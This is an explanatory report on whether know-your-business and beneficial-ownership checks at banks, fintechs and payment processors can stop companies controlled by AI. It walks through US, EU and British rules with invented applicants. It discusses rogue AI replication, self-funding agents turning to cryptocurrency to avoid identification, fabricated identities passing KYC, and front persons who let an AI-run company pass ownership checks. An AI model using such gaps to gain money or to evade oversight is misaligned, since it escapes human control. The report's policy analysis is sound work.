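# Know-your-business checks as a barrier to companies controlled by AI

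## What is a know-your-business check, and when is a company run by an AI?

In a know-your-business check (KYB), a bank, fintech or payment processor vets a company that applies for a financial account. Fintechs are technology firms that offer accounts, usually through a licensed bank, and payment processors let merchants take card and online payments. The check should establish whether the company legally exists, who owns and controls it, what it trades in and how much risk it brings. KYB includes an identity check on each individual behind the company, called know-your-customer (KYC). Banks do this work under a legal duty called customer due diligence, which requires them to identify the customer, understand what the account is for and monitor it for as long as it stays open.

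A company can exist without a bank or payment account, but it can't do much. Employees expect their wages by bank transfer, suppliers and tax authorities have to be paid, and an online shop can receive card payments only through a processor. Setting up the company is easier. Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2020), in *A Field Experiment on Regulatory Compliance in the Finance Industry*, put the price of a shell company at between a few hundred and a few thousand dollars, with the paperwork done online within days. Many American states do not ask who owns a limited liability company when someone registers it, so the account application is often the first point at which anybody has a duty to find out who is behind the company.

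The duty exists because companies make good cover for criminals. Cash is bulky and conspicuous, so people with illegal income need to move it through banks. If a bank does not know the real person behind a shell company, the account is in practice anonymous and nobody can trace the transfers. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that writes the world's anti-money-laundering standards, therefore requires banks to find out who that person is. FATF sets the rule, states turn it into national law, and banks apply it to customers. Findley and colleagues point out that if the banks and the firms that sell companies fail to apply it, no one else will.

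A company's beneficial owner is the natural person who ultimately owns or controls it, even if the register names someone else. *Concealment of Beneficial Ownership* (2018), by FATF and the Egmont Group (an association of national financial intelligence units), defines a shell company as one with no independent operations, significant assets, ongoing business or employees. It distinguishes shells from front companies, which do real business that disguises illicit money, and from shelf companies, which someone registers and leaves dormant. Shell companies are legal. The shell definition fits AI-run companies awkwardly, because a firm whose work is all done by software may have no staff or premises but still have products, customers and income. To a bank, it could look like a shell in some respects and a healthy small business in others.

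### AI-operated and AI-controlled companies

*Superintelligence and Law* (2026) gives the example of a human founder who starts a company and uses a group of AI agents instead of hiring a small technical and operations team. AI agents are AI systems that plan and carry out tasks by themselves. After the founder's first instructions, the agents act without human oversight and report back. The early results look promising.

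A company can be run by an AI in two senses. In an AI-operated company, AI agents do the daily work while a human owner directs them and can stop them. A company fits this description as long as its founder reads the agents' reports, can change the plan and can switch the agents off. In an AI-controlled company, an AI that no human directs makes the decisions, regardless of whose name is on the company's papers.

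A company that uses AI can become a company run by AI without any event that a bank would see. If the founder stops reading the reports, loses the passwords or dies, the company register and the bank's signature card stay the same. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao et al., 2026) describes how this can happen with AI agents in general. Once an agent earns enough to pay for its own computing, it can carry on after its operator has lost interest or disappeared. The agents analysed in the paper still pursue goals that a developer set, such as steady revenue. A company can therefore come under AI control without the AI having aims of its own, if people stop directing it.

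When an AI operates a company, existing law has a fairly natural candidate for the customer, namely whoever deployed the AI. *SoK* (2026), a survey of the security of AI agents in commerce, proposes that deployers complete know-your-customer (KYC) checks when they deploy an agent, which ties a legal identity to it. The agent would count as an automated process, not a regulated party. This works while the deployer remains answerable, but not if the deployer has disappeared or gave a false identity.

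### Why the question arises in AI safety

Researchers who worry about losing control of AI systems care about money because computing costs money. In November 2024, METR, a research organisation that measures how much AI systems can do on their own, published an early analysis of the problem, which it called rogue replication. The analysis covered the money such AI agents would need, their lack of legal legitimacy and the barriers to their growth. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey that draws on METR's work, divides the ability to replicate into making money, acquiring computing resources, installing and maintaining copies, and adapting to obstacles. It argues that this ability should be treated differently from other dangerous capabilities because shutting down a server no longer works once the system also runs elsewhere.

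On money, the most explicit account since then is the one by Qu and colleagues. An agent pays its own way when

$$\mathbb{E}[R] \geq C_{\text{op}},$$

where $R$ is its revenue over some period, a day or a week, and $C_{\text{op}}$ is what it costs to run over the same period: model usage, outside tools, servers, transaction fees and the waste from failed attempts. The condition is simple, and the evidence that anything meets it for long is thin. They cite an agent that earned about $200 in a week from more than 2,000 blog posts, but the source is its builder's own post on LinkedIn. They also cite a benchmark of freelance projects on which leading agents succeeded 2.5% of the time. That figure dates from 2025, and agents have improved a good deal since, so it is weak evidence about what they can earn now. Success rates also leave out costs, and Qu and colleagues note the lack of any benchmark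 that measures revenue and expenses together.

KYB is a barrier to legal legitimacy because an AI has no birth certificate, passport or tax number. *The Agent Economy* (2026) concludes that an agent cannot use traditional financial services unless a legal entity sponsors it, and that even a shell company or trust leaves it dependent on human directors or beneficiaries. Qu and colleagues therefore expect self-funding agents to rely on cryptocurrency, since whoever holds the cryptographic key controls the funds and no one has to show identification. Some providers of AI models and cloud computing already accept cryptocurrency. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* (2025) calls the ability to acquire it virtually indistinguishable from the ability to acquire resources.

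That limits what a KYB check could achieve. An agent that only wants to rent servers might never apply for a bank account. The check matters for an AI that wants employees, premises, suppliers who insist on a bank transfer, and customers who pay by card. It is unclear how much of the danger comes from AIs of this second kind, though an AI that can deal only with counterparties that take cryptocurrency has a smaller economy to work in.

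As for barriers to growth, Qu and colleagues reduce the matter to a race,

$$\lambda_{\text{spawn}} > \lambda_{\text{takedown}},$$

meaning that a family of agents persists if it starts working copies faster than others shut them down. Others stress how hard it is to get that far. An AI acting on its own would have to steal or recreate its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and the most capable models may need specialised hardware, as *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) acknowledges. That hardware barrier may be eroding. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, write that models may soon be able to replicate without access to a data centre, and cite a post from Anthropic's red team of October 2026.

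Qu and colleagues consider the objection that governments and platforms will simply prevent such agents, and reply that central control affects how common the agents are but cannot rule them out. That seems right, but it does limited damage to the case for financial checks, because bank screening also mostly works by making ordinary crime rarer, slower and more expensive.

FATF's 2025 horizon scan, *Artificial Intelligence and Deepfakes*, describes AI agents that could launder money with minimal human oversight, moving it through hundreds of accounts in other people's names. In each of its worked scenarios, a criminal has started the agents. The scan does not consider the possibility that no human is behind the account.

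### Four ways an AI could stand behind an account

The name on the application can relate to the AI in four quite different ways.

**An informed front person.** A front person is someone named as owner or director who does not decide what the company does. In this case, the person knows that an AI makes the decisions but signs anyway, for a fee or out of sympathy or curiosity. Banks have long dealt with people who front for other humans, and regulators call such people nominees or straw men.

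The signatory of a company run by an AI may not know who is in charge. For example, someone might take a job as the local manager of a small company and deal with its founder only by message, without knowing that the founder is an AI. Concealment schemes already use people in this way. The Egmont Group says that professional intermediaries help to hide owners "either complicitly or unwittingly". One warning sign that FATF and the Egmont Group list is a person who is a signatory to company accounts without sufficient explanation.

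With **a false or stolen identity**, the person on the form does not exist, or exists and has never heard of the company. FATF reports cases in one jurisdiction where criminals merged details of victims and suspects into "hybrid" identities and opened bank accounts with them. AI developers and governments also watch for the ability to use false identities in models. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests advanced AI, describes a test of whether a model can get a fabricated identity past a simple KYC system. It calls this skill crucial for rogue agents trying to access traditional finance.

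**No natural person at all.** The company has no human owner or manager and does not claim to have one. A small legal literature discusses such companies. *How to Count AIs* (2026) cites the argument that autonomous code can control a legal entity through private ordering, meaning the company's own agreements. The paper also proposes a new kind of entity for AI agents, the "A-corp", whose founders would have to disclose its owners. American rules require a company opening an account to name at least one individual with significant responsibility for running it, so a company with no such person cannot truthfully complete an ordinary application.

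These cases can overlap. If the unknowing manager lists herself on the form as the person in control, she is a real person making an honest mistake. If she lists the founder she believes is real, she unknowingly gives the bank a false identity. A front person who starts out unaware may also learn the truth later and stay.

### Identity and control

| Case | Person on the form | Identity details | Claim that this person is in control |
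|---|---|---|---|
| Informed front person | Real, knows an AI decides | True | False, and the person knows it |
| Unknowing signatory | Real, believes a human is in charge | True | False, made in good faith |
| False or stolen identity | Invented, or real and unaware | Invented, or true of someone else | False |
| No natural person | Nobody | None | None |

A bank can verify an applicant's identity more easily than it can verify that she runs the company. It can compare her face with the photograph on a passport or driving licence, check her address against a database, and consult credit files and other banks. No comparable document shows who actually runs the company. Articles of association and board minutes record who has the authority to make decisions, but a front person may hold all of that authority and never use it.

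Under the *CDD Rule Consolidated FAQs* (2026) from FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crimes bureau, a bank must verify the identity of each beneficial owner a company names, but it may generally take the company's word that these are the right people. It need not investigate the ownership structure independently, provided it knows of no facts that would reasonably call the information into question. FinCEN says it does not want "nominees" or "straw men", but it makes the company responsible for naming its ultimate owners. The legal definition of control varies between jurisdictions.

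So a bank could do everything the rule asks, verify a real person's genuine passport, and still open an account for a company that an AI controls. The same checks might have caught a false identity. To find out who controls the company, the bank has to rely on indirect evidence: whether the applicant can explain the business, whether the story fits the website and the suppliers, and what the account does afterwards. The American rule, set out in the Federal Register's *Customer Due Diligence Requirements for Financial Institutions* (2016), makes the information gathered at opening the baseline for judging later activity, but that comparison would not flag an AI that trades exactly as its application said it would.

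Verifying identity still has some value when the person named as controlling a company does not actually control it. The authorities have someone they can find, question and prosecute, and that prospect may deter some people who would otherwise lend their names. But finding that person does not stop the company if she has no power over the AI system that runs it, and an unknowing signatory may learn of the problem only after others have.

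## What happens between a company's application and its first payment?

Joan Pruitt, an invented applicant, lives in Ohio and has just formed Pruitt Scheduling LLC there. The company sells appointment software to dental practices for $60 a month. She owns all of it, employs nobody and works from her spare room. She needs an account to hold money and a way to take card payments, so she applies to a traditional bank, a fintech and a payment processor. Most founders would choose either the bank or the fintech, but this example includes both to show how differently providers can carry out the same legal duty.

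### The traditional bank

An American bank has to follow the Customer Identification Program (CIP) rule, which regulators issued in 2003 under the USA PATRIOT Act. Under the current text, eCFR's *Customer identification program requirements for banks*, each bank writes its own procedures to suit its size, its customers and the ways it opens accounts. The procedures must give it a "reasonable belief that it knows the true identity of each customer". Whatever else they contain, the bank must collect this information before it opens an account:

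| Item | Individual | Company |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Yes | Yes |
| Date of birth | Yes | Does not apply |
| Address | Home or business street address | Principal place of business, local office or other physical location |
| Identification number | US tax number; a foreigner may instead give the number of a passport or similar official document | US tax number; a foreign business without a number supplies government documents that certify its existence |

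The customer here is Pruitt Scheduling, so the CIP rule by itself requires the company's details, not Joan's. FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, part of the manual that American bank examiners share, adds that when an agent in the legal sense (someone who acts for another) opens an account, the bank must identify the person the agent represents. If Joan has an AI agent fill in the form, the company is still the customer. When an individual opens an account for something that is not a legal person, such as a civic club, the manual treats that individual as the customer. By the same logic, if someone opened an account for an AI with no company around it, the bank would have to identify the person who opened it.

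The bank records Joan as the company's beneficial owner under the customer due diligence rule that FinCEN (2016) added. Under the CIP rule alone, the bank would collect information about the people with authority over a company's account only if it could not verify the company in any other way.

The bank then compares Joan's answers with outside records. To check the company, it can search the state's business register or ask for formation documents. A match shows that the state accepted a filing, but not that the company does any business. If the bank confirms that Joan has applied for a company tax number, it may open the account before the federal tax authority issues the number.

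To verify Joan's identity, the bank can use an unexpired identity document, the databases and credit files already mentioned, or direct contact with her. It needs to confirm only enough details to know who she is. Because counterfeit documents are easy to get, FFIEC encourages banks to review more than one. The rules are slightly looser for beneficial owners, for whom a bank may rely on a copy of the document.

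Since September 2026 banks have also had clear permission to accept mobile driving licences, even from customers who apply online. *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Treatment of Verifiable Digital Credentials*, from FinCEN and the banking regulators, describes a record that the issuer signs digitally and binds to one device. The holder unlocks it with a PIN, fingerprint or face scan. Such a licence should be much harder to forge than a photograph of a plastic card. If the holder uses a PIN, though, the bank learns only that whoever has the phone knows the PIN.

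Banks screen applicants against the lists of the Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), the Treasury office that runs American sanctions. This duty is separate from the CIP rule, which requires banks to compare customers with terrorist lists that the Treasury designates, though FFIEC notes that no such list existed when it published the manual. Banks also search their records when law enforcement sends them the names of suspects, and many search the news for reports that connect an applicant with crime, a check known as adverse media or negative news screening. These checks all rely on names, so they can catch a known criminal who uses his own name, but they give the bank no information about an unremarkable person who signs for somebody else, or for an AI.

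Joan also describes her product and customers and estimates her monthly payments, and the bank keeps her answers as an expected-activity profile to compare with later transactions. The legal minimum is modest, since FinCEN allows the profile to consist of self-evident facts such as the type of customer and account, and lets banks decide whether to use risk ratings.

If everything matches, the bank opens the account. The CIP rule does not specify whether an employee or software makes that decision. It requires the bank to have written procedures for when it cannot establish who the customer is, including when to refuse an account, close one it has already opened, or file a suspicious activity report. The bank must collect the customer's data before opening the account but may verify them within a reasonable time afterwards, so the procedures must also set the terms on which the customer may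 use the account in the meantime. Joan's first payment could therefore arrive before the bank has finished checking her.

The bank may not check the company's ownership again. Until February 2026, banks had to identify a company's owners each time it opened another account. According to ABA Banking Journal's *FinCEN eases beneficial ownership reporting requirements* (2026), they now do so when the company opens its first account, when they learn of facts that cast doubt on the earlier information, and when their own risk procedures call for it. American banks open between 140 and 160 million accounts a year, so the change saves them considerable work. But a new account no longer automatically requires somebody to confirm who owns and runs the company, which would matter if Joan had since stopped being involved in the business. The loss is probably small, because banks mostly took the customer's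 word for it anyway.

### The fintech and its sponsor bank

Joan's next application goes through a fintech's website. The fintech has no banking licence, so a licensed bank, called the sponsor bank, holds the accounts that customers see under the fintech's brand. Meow, an American fintech for businesses, works this way with Cross River Bank and Grasshopper Bank. A fintech may also connect to its sponsor bank through software sold by another company, such as Synctera.

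Synctera publishes a guide to what its fintech clients must collect from a company opening an account. The company must give its legal name, a legal address that is not a post office box, its tax number, company type, industry and website, and the sponsor bank requires proof of formation. The beneficial owners are anyone above an ownership threshold plus one person who manages the company. Each supplies the same identity data as an individual customer, along with a job title and ownership share. The person who opens the account then certifies electronically that the information is complete and correct to the best of their knowledge.

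The bank can generally take that certification on trust, and Synctera observes that the United States has no central source of truth about who owns American companies. FinCEN reasonably defends this arrangement by arguing that even false ownership details can help investigators, since they can show unlawful intent and lead to accomplices. But this benefit comes after the event and depends on someone having started an investigation.

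Software does most of the comparing. Synctera uses two outside vendors. Socure verifies individuals, checks them for fraud and screens them against watchlists, while Middesk looks up the company's state registration and screens the company for sanctions. When a check fails or is inconclusive, the fintech asks for more documents, perhaps a utility bill or a photo of an identity document. The guide warns that no automated system is foolproof.

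Joan's trade matters at this point because sponsor banks keep lists of businesses they prohibit or treat as high-risk. The guide gives typical examples: cryptocurrency firms, gambling sites, pawn shops, arms dealers, cannabis companies, and offshore and shell companies. Software for dentists is on none of these lists. But if the bank takes her one-woman company for a shell, Joan can expect enhanced due diligence. This can mean a request for financial or bank statements to verify revenue, a search for negative news, an inquiry into the company's other business relationships and closer monitoring of its payments.

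*Business Banking Account for an LLC* (Arvanaghi, 2026), an article on Meow's own website, describes an application in which an AI agent does nearly everything. The agent creates the account, reads the passcode that arrives by email, and submits the company's details and documents. Joan would only have to verify her identity, which Arvanaghi estimates would take about five minutes. She would open a link to Plaid, an identity verification company, enter her Social Security number (the personal tax number of most Americans), photograph her driving licence and take a selfie. The article is marketing, so the process may be less smooth than it suggests, but it is good evidence that Meow intends to reserve the identity check for a human.

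Regulators have also reduced the amount an applicant has to type. Banks used to have to collect all nine digits of a Social Security number directly from the customer. Since a June 2025 order, they may get tax numbers from a third party instead (Mondaq, *FinCEN And Banking Agencies Allow Banks To Collect Customers' SSNs*). One reason for the change was that customers worried about data breaches had become reluctant to share the number (Goodwin, *Agencies Permit Banks And Credit Unions To Obtain Customer TINs*, 2025). In August 2025 the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures American deposits and supervises many banks, agreed to accept forms that a bank has filled in beforehand. The customer must be able to correct the details, and the bank's process must account for the risk of fraudulent applications (Ballard Spahr, *FDIC Clarifies That CIP Rule Does Not Preclude Using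 Pre-populated Customer Information*, 2025).

FinCEN proposed something similar for beneficial owners in November 2026. According to Crowell & Moring's *FinCEN Proposes Changes to the Customer Due Diligence (CDD) Rule* (2026), a vendor could supply an owner's details as long as the person opening the account certified them. These changes probably give up little security, because criminals can buy stolen tax numbers and an applicant who knows one has not proved much.

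### Who answers for the fintech's checks

The fintech gathers Joan's information and keeps evidence of it for the bank's audit trail, while the sponsor bank sets the policy, approves the questions and decides which trades to exclude. Joan may never deal with anyone at the bank. A bank may hire a third party to verify customers, but FFIEC says the bank remains ultimately responsible for complying with the CIP rule.

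The rule separately lets a financial institution rely on another institution's checks if the other institution has its own anti-money-laundering duties, has a federal regulator, and certifies every year that it is carrying out those duties. Mondaq's *U.S. Banking Regulators Target Bank-Fintech Partnerships* (2024) notes that the fintech in these partnerships is very often unregulated. An unregulated fintech cannot meet these conditions, so it acts as the bank's contractor, and the bank's compliance is at fault if the fintech's checks are faulty.

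Regulators worry about this arrangement, and in July 2024 the Federal Reserve and two other agencies issued a joint statement on the risks of offering deposit accounts through third parties. Mondaq lists several: a bank that relies heavily on a fintech can lose control over its own deposits, it may have limited access to the fintech's records, and the fintech may put growth ahead of the bank's obligations. The last risk is the most relevant to KYB, because the fintech that talks to Joan earns money by accepting her, while the bank answers to the regulator if she should have been rejected.

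In September 2026 the agencies proposed a lighter regime that would withdraw the joint statement and replace their general 2023 guidance on third parties. According to National Law Review's *Banking Agencies Propose to Replace the 2023 Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026), examiners would defer to a bank's reasonable judgements, and banks would reserve closer oversight for relationships with a material likelihood of serious harm. Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026) says banks would stay liable for what their contractors do, and advises fintechs not to expect easier treatment from their partner banks. The Federal Reserve's *Agencies extend comment period for proposed third-party risk management guidance* (2026) announced an extension in November, and the 2023 guidance applies until the agencies adopt a replacement.

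### The payment processor

To charge a dentist's card, Joan needs an acquirer, a bank that belongs to the card networks and collects card payments for merchants. Small companies usually sign up with a payment processor such as Stripe or Square, which deals with the acquirer for them. Many American processors fall outside the legal definition of a money services business because they only move payments for goods and services through the banking system. Their checks on merchants are then required largely by the card networks' rules and by their contracts with acquirers.

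Processors ask for much the same identity data as a bank, but they also assess the risk of losing money on a customer. Suppose a dental practice pays Joan for a year in advance and her company, Pruitt Scheduling, disappears a month later. The practice can dispute the charge, and its bank takes the money back (a chargeback). If Pruitt Scheduling has nothing left, the processor or the acquirer bears the loss. So the processor wants to know what Joan sells, how large her sales will be and how long customers wait for what they have paid for. It checks that her website shows the product, prices, refund terms and contact details, and that these match her application. It also assigns her a category code. Software does much of this, and staff review the cases it flags.

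An AI-controlled company with a real product could do well in such a review. The processor is checking whether customers will get what they paid for, and they may, no matter who runs the company.

Some processors let merchants start before the checks are complete. According to Stripe's documentation, platforms that sign up sellers can collect all the required details at the outset, or collect a minimum first and the rest once the seller reaches a certain volume or deadline. If the details do not arrive, Stripe can stop the seller's payouts or card charges. The processor can take this risk because it receives the money before the merchant does. Joan might take her first $60 on the day she applies, but the processor can hold it until it is satisfied, or refund the dentist. She also needs a bank account to receive the payout, so the bank's or fintech's check gives the processor some reassurance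 beyond its own.

The acquirer will also check Joan's application against a list of merchants that other acquirers have dropped. The best-known list is Mastercard's MATCH. Mastercard requires acquirers to search it before they sign a merchant. They must also add, within five days, any merchant they terminate for reasons such as excessive chargebacks, fraud, money laundering or illegal transactions. An entry stays on the list for five years. Mastercard allows acquirers to accept a merchant on the list, but many refuse. Visa runs a similar service.

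MATCH entries list the names of a company's principal owners as well as its business details, so a dishonest merchant who forms a new company under the same personal name should still produce a match. MATCH is one of the few parts of the process in which a provider learns what happened to an owner's earlier businesses. It works less well against an operator who can find a new front person each time, and it has no information about someone who has never run a business.

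### Britain and the European Union

Joan would face similar questions in London or Dublin, because Britain's Money Laundering Regulations of 2017 and the EU's anti-money-laundering directives require much the same customer due diligence as American rules. But there, verification should normally come before the relationship starts. A firm may open an account earlier if it prevents transactions until the checks are done, whereas an American bank has more freedom to let a customer use the account while it verifies her.

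British and EU law also put these duties directly on licensed payment and electronic-money companies, so a fintech with such a licence is itself responsible for them. Britain has also moved part of the check to company registration. Since November 2025, its company register, Companies House, has required new directors to verify their identity, and it is phasing in the same requirement for existing directors and people with significant control. In the EU, a single regulation will replace much of the current mix of national rules from July 2027.

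### Which steps need a living person

Practice varies between providers, but the steps in Joan's three applications sort roughly as follows.

| Step | What the provider compares | Who or what usually decides | What it takes to pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company's existence | Application with state register or formation papers | Software | Correct data |
| Company's tax number | Number with tax authority's letter or a database | Software | Correct data |
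| Owner's personal details | Application with credit files and public databases | Software | Correct data about a real person |
| Identity document | Document with application | Software, then staff if unclear | A genuine document, or a copy |
| Selfie or branch visit | Face with photograph on the document | Software or branch staff | A living person |
| Sanctions, news and terminated merchants | Names with lists and reports | Software, then staff if a name matches | No match |
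| Ownership certification | Statement with facts the provider already knows | Software | A signature, often electronic |
| Business description and website | Application with website and lists of excluded trades | Software, then staff if unclear | A consistent account |
| Manual review | The whole file | Staff | Good answers, sometimes by phone or video |

Only the selfie or branch visit is designed to show that a living person is present, and the CIP rule requires neither. It requires banks that use non-documentary methods to have procedures for customers who never appear in person, but lets them choose the methods. Synctera says its sponsor banks want a selfie from foreign individuals, while its requirements for Americans do not mention one. Arvanaghi describes a selfie as a standard step at Meow. So whether Joan has to show her face depends on where she applies and which country she comes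 from.

Even if Joan takes a selfie, it shows only that she was present for a few minutes and matched her licence. A reviewer who phones her can learn more by asking, for example, what happens in her software when a patient cancels, or why she expects $9,000 in her first month. Someone who only lent her name to the company could struggle to answer, though she might not if she had been well briefed. The CIP rule lists contacting the customer as one method a bank may use, but the bank can open Joan's account without calling her if her data match and her trade looks low-risk.

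## Whom does the law treat as the person in control?

Joan Pruitt owned all of her company and ran it herself, so she could truthfully put her name in every box. It is harder to know whose name to enter when several people share a company, or when the person with the title does not make the decisions. American law defines a beneficial owner by an ownership test and a control test, both set out in eCFR's *Beneficial ownership requirements for legal entity customers*.

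The ownership test covers every individual who holds 25 percent or more of the company's equity, directly or through other companies, contracts or informal understandings. The control test covers one individual with "significant responsibility to control, manage, or direct" the company, such as a chief executive, president or managing member. At most four people can each hold 25 percent, so a company names up to four owners and one controller, who may also be an owner.

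Ownership held through other companies counts. In an example from FinCEN's *CDD Rule FAQs*, companies A and B each own half of the customer. Allan owns 60 percent of A, which gives him 30 percent of the customer, so the customer must name him. It must also name Betty, who holds 20 percent through A and 16⅔ percent through B, for a total of 36⅔ percent. It does not have to name Carl or Diane as owners, because they hold only 16⅔ percent each.

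The ownership test does not always identify a human. If a trust holds the 25 percent stake, the law treats the trustee as the owner, and if the trustee is a law firm, the bank need not name any natural person as an owner. Nonprofit corporations do not have to name owners. The control test still applies in both cases, and it is the only test that requires every company to name a living individual, apart from exempt customers such as regulated banks and listed companies. FinCEN expects this person to be a senior official who is responsible for how the organisation is run and has access to information about its daily operations.

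The bank verifies that the people named exist, but it generally relies on the applicant's statement, made to the best of their knowledge, that these are the right people. According to Crowell & Moring's *FinCEN’s Final Rule on Beneficial Ownership and the Administration’s New Initiatives* (2016), FinCEN decided against requiring notarised certificates or board approval because the benefit would not justify the delay. It also rejected a stricter standard of knowledge, since even a corporate secretary may not know about private arrangements between owners further up the ownership chain.

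FinCEN lets a bank rely on the certificate only if the bank knows of no facts that cast doubt on it. Crowell & Moring read this condition as a caution against wilful blindness, and a bank that ignored such facts could be liable.

### A manager who passes on an AI's decisions

Suppose Joan sells Pruitt Scheduling to five investors, who take 20 percent each and appoint Neil Garrity as president. The investors collect the profits and take no part in running the company. Neil has an AI agent that sets prices, picks suppliers and decides which customers to pursue. He signs what it drafts and has never overruled it. Nobody gives it instructions any more. The company applies for an account at a new bank, and Neil fills in the standard American form.

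| Question | Neil's answer | Is it true? |
|---|---|---|
| Name and address of the company | Pruitt Scheduling LLC, Ohio | Yes |
| Every individual with 25 percent or more | Not applicable | Yes, the largest stake is 20 percent |
| One individual with significant responsibility for managing the company | Neil Garrity, president | True of his office, doubtful in substance |
| Certification that the answers are correct to the best of his knowledge | Signed | Yes, if he believes his job fits the definition |
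| Who makes the business decisions? (not on the form) | "I do" | No |

The regulation lists a president as an example of a controller. The investors appointed Neil, he signs the contracts, and he can see everything the agent does, so on a literal reading he can honestly give his own name. FinCEN's statement that it does not want "nominees" or "straw men" suggests that he cannot, because a president who only passes on decisions is close to being a straw man. But a straw man stands in for someone else whose name belongs on the form. There is no such person here, because the AI is not an individual and the investors do not manage anything.

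So Neil could complete the standard form without an obvious lie, unless he held no real office or the investors had made him president only to satisfy the bank. In either case, his answer on control would be plainly false. Otherwise, he would have to lie only if the bank asked who actually makes the company's decisions, and the American rule does not require it to ask.

The ownership test has a similar gap because it counts only individuals. The regulation covers informal understandings, so the answer "not applicable" would be false if the investors were secretly holding their shares for a sixth person. It would arguably be true if they were holding the shares for the AI.

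Neil might also tell a bank employee that he has to ask the system before answering a question about prices. That would be unusual, but it is unclear whether it would "reasonably call into question" the information on the form, since his name and title are both correct. FinCEN's FAQs do not cover a controller who takes direction from software.

### The international, European and British tests

FATF tells banks to look for the person in control in a fixed order. A bank starts with natural persons who have a controlling ownership interest, for which countries commonly use a threshold of 25 percent. If there are none, or if the bank doubts that the owners are in control, it looks for natural persons who exercise control by other means. If that also fails, it identifies the natural person who holds the position of senior managing official.

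At Neil's company, the search for a large owner finds nobody. The search for control by other means would identify a human who gave Neil his instructions, but not an AI, because FATF's definition covers only natural persons. The bank therefore falls back on Neil. This is correct under the rule, since he holds the senior position and the fallback does not require him to make the decisions.

| | Ownership test | Control test | If nobody qualifies |
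|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 25 percent or more | One individual with significant responsibility, in every case | The company must still name a controller |
| FATF standard | Controlling interest | Control by other means | Identify the senior managing official |
| EU regulation, from July 2027 | 25 percent or more | Control by other means, including through nominees | Record that there is no beneficial owner, and identify the senior managing officials |
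| Britain | More than 25 percent of shares or votes | Ultimate control over the management | The firm may treat the senior manager as the beneficial owner |

British firms may treat a senior manager as a company's beneficial owner only after they have exhausted all possible means of finding the beneficial owner, and they must keep a written record of what they did. The EU's current directive has a similar condition. Under the new regulation, banks still identify senior managers when there is no beneficial owner, but those managers no longer count as beneficial owners.

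An American bank would therefore list Neil as a beneficial owner, much as it listed Joan. An EU bank applying the new regulation would record that Pruitt Scheduling has no identified beneficial owner and that Neil is its senior manager. The EU record is closer to the truth, and a reviewer who saw it might ask who tells Neil what to do. But many ordinary companies with scattered shareholders will have the same entry, so it does little to distinguish a company that an AI controls.

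In British company law, a "shadow director" is someone whose instructions the directors are accustomed to follow. If Neil took his instructions from a retired founder, she would probably be a shadow director and would have to appear on the company register as a person with significant control. The law was written on the assumption that such instructions come from a person.

### What ownership registers add

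A bank that doubts an applicant's answers could compare them with an official register of owners, if there were one. Congress tried to create one with the Corporate Transparency Act of 2021, which required most small companies to report their beneficial owners to FinCEN. Its control test covered everyone with substantial control of a company, while the banks' test covers just one person. The Act's definition of beneficial owner excluded people acting as nominees "on behalf of another individual". Read literally, that exclusion would not apply to someone who fronts for an AI, so a front person with enough formal authority would have had to be reported as an owner.

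Companies began reporting in January 2024. In March 2025 FinCEN exempted every company formed in the United States and kept the reporting duty only for foreign companies that register to do business in a state. Pruitt Scheduling, an Ohio company, therefore does not have to report. The Act also required FinCEN to bring the banks' rule into line with the register, and FinCEN still planned to do so in 2024, according to its *Beneficial Ownership Requirements for Legal Entity Customers*. Now that domestic companies are exempt, a bank would find little in the register to compare with an ordinary American applicant's form.

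FinCEN has also reduced how often banks must ask about a company's owners, through the order of February 2026 described earlier, and the savings could be large. In 2024, FinCEN assumed that 15,221 institutions each opened 1.5 company accounts per working day and spent 80 minutes on the owners of each, for a total of 7.6 million hours and about $373 million a year. The estimate is crude because it assumes that a mutual fund opens as many accounts as a national bank. The order saves only the time and money spent on repeat accounts. According to the SBA Office of Advocacy, a US government office that represents small businesses, FinCEN judged the change unlikely to undermine the system.

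For ordinary companies that seems right, but an AI may take control after the first account is open. If a bank's risk procedures then call for a new check, the bank can reuse the old information as long as the customer confirms, "verbally or in writing", that it is still accurate. National Law Review's *FinCEN Relaxes the Requirements to Identify the Beneficial Owners* (2026) suggests that a new signatory on the account might give the bank reason to doubt what it has on file. So Joan's old bank would probably have noticed when Neil replaced her, but it would not have noticed when he stopped questioning the agent. Even before the order, banks did not have to ask about ownership again during routine periodic reviews, and in 2016 FinCEN called the duty a "snapshot".

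Britain has moved in the other direction. The Companies House register lists people with significant control, meaning those who hold more than 25 percent of the shares or votes, can appoint or remove most of the board, or otherwise exercise significant influence or control. They and the directors can complete the new identity check through the government's online login or an authorised agent such as an accountant. Companies House planned a twelve-month transition for existing directors.

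If Pruitt Scheduling were British, the register would show Neil as a director with a verified identity and state that the company has no person with significant control. Both entries would be correct. Like a bank's identity check, the register's identity verification works against invented and stolen identities but does little about a willing front person. British firms are not allowed to rely on the register alone when they identify a customer's owners.

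EU countries also keep ownership registers. The EU's highest court ended general public access to them in 2022 on privacy grounds, but banks can still consult them when they check a customer.

### Can an AI control a company lawfully?

Some legal scholars argue that an AI does not need a human officer to run a company. In 2014 Shawn Bayern, an American law professor, argued that anyone could give an autonomous system the practical benefits of legal personality by putting it in charge of a limited liability company (LLC). In his scheme, a founder forms the LLC and adopts an operating agreement, the contract that governs it, under which the company does whatever the system decides. The founder then leaves, and the company has no members. The law would still not recognise the system as a person, but it would recognise the LLC that the system controls.

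LoPucki (2018), in *Algorithmic Entities*, took this argument further. Through the company, the system could own property, make contracts, hire lawyers and claim a right to privacy. It could also form more companies and put other systems in charge of them. LoPucki expected such companies to do best in crime, because a system without a body is harder to catch and impossible to punish. He gave four reasons why governments would struggle to prevent this:

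- Algorithms can lawfully have exclusive control of American LLCs and of most types of company in most countries.
- A company can quickly move its registration to a jurisdiction with more convenient rules.
- Governments, especially in the United States, cannot tell who controls the companies they register, so they cannot tell which ones have no human controller.
- States compete for registrations, so a state that tightened its rules would lose business to the others.

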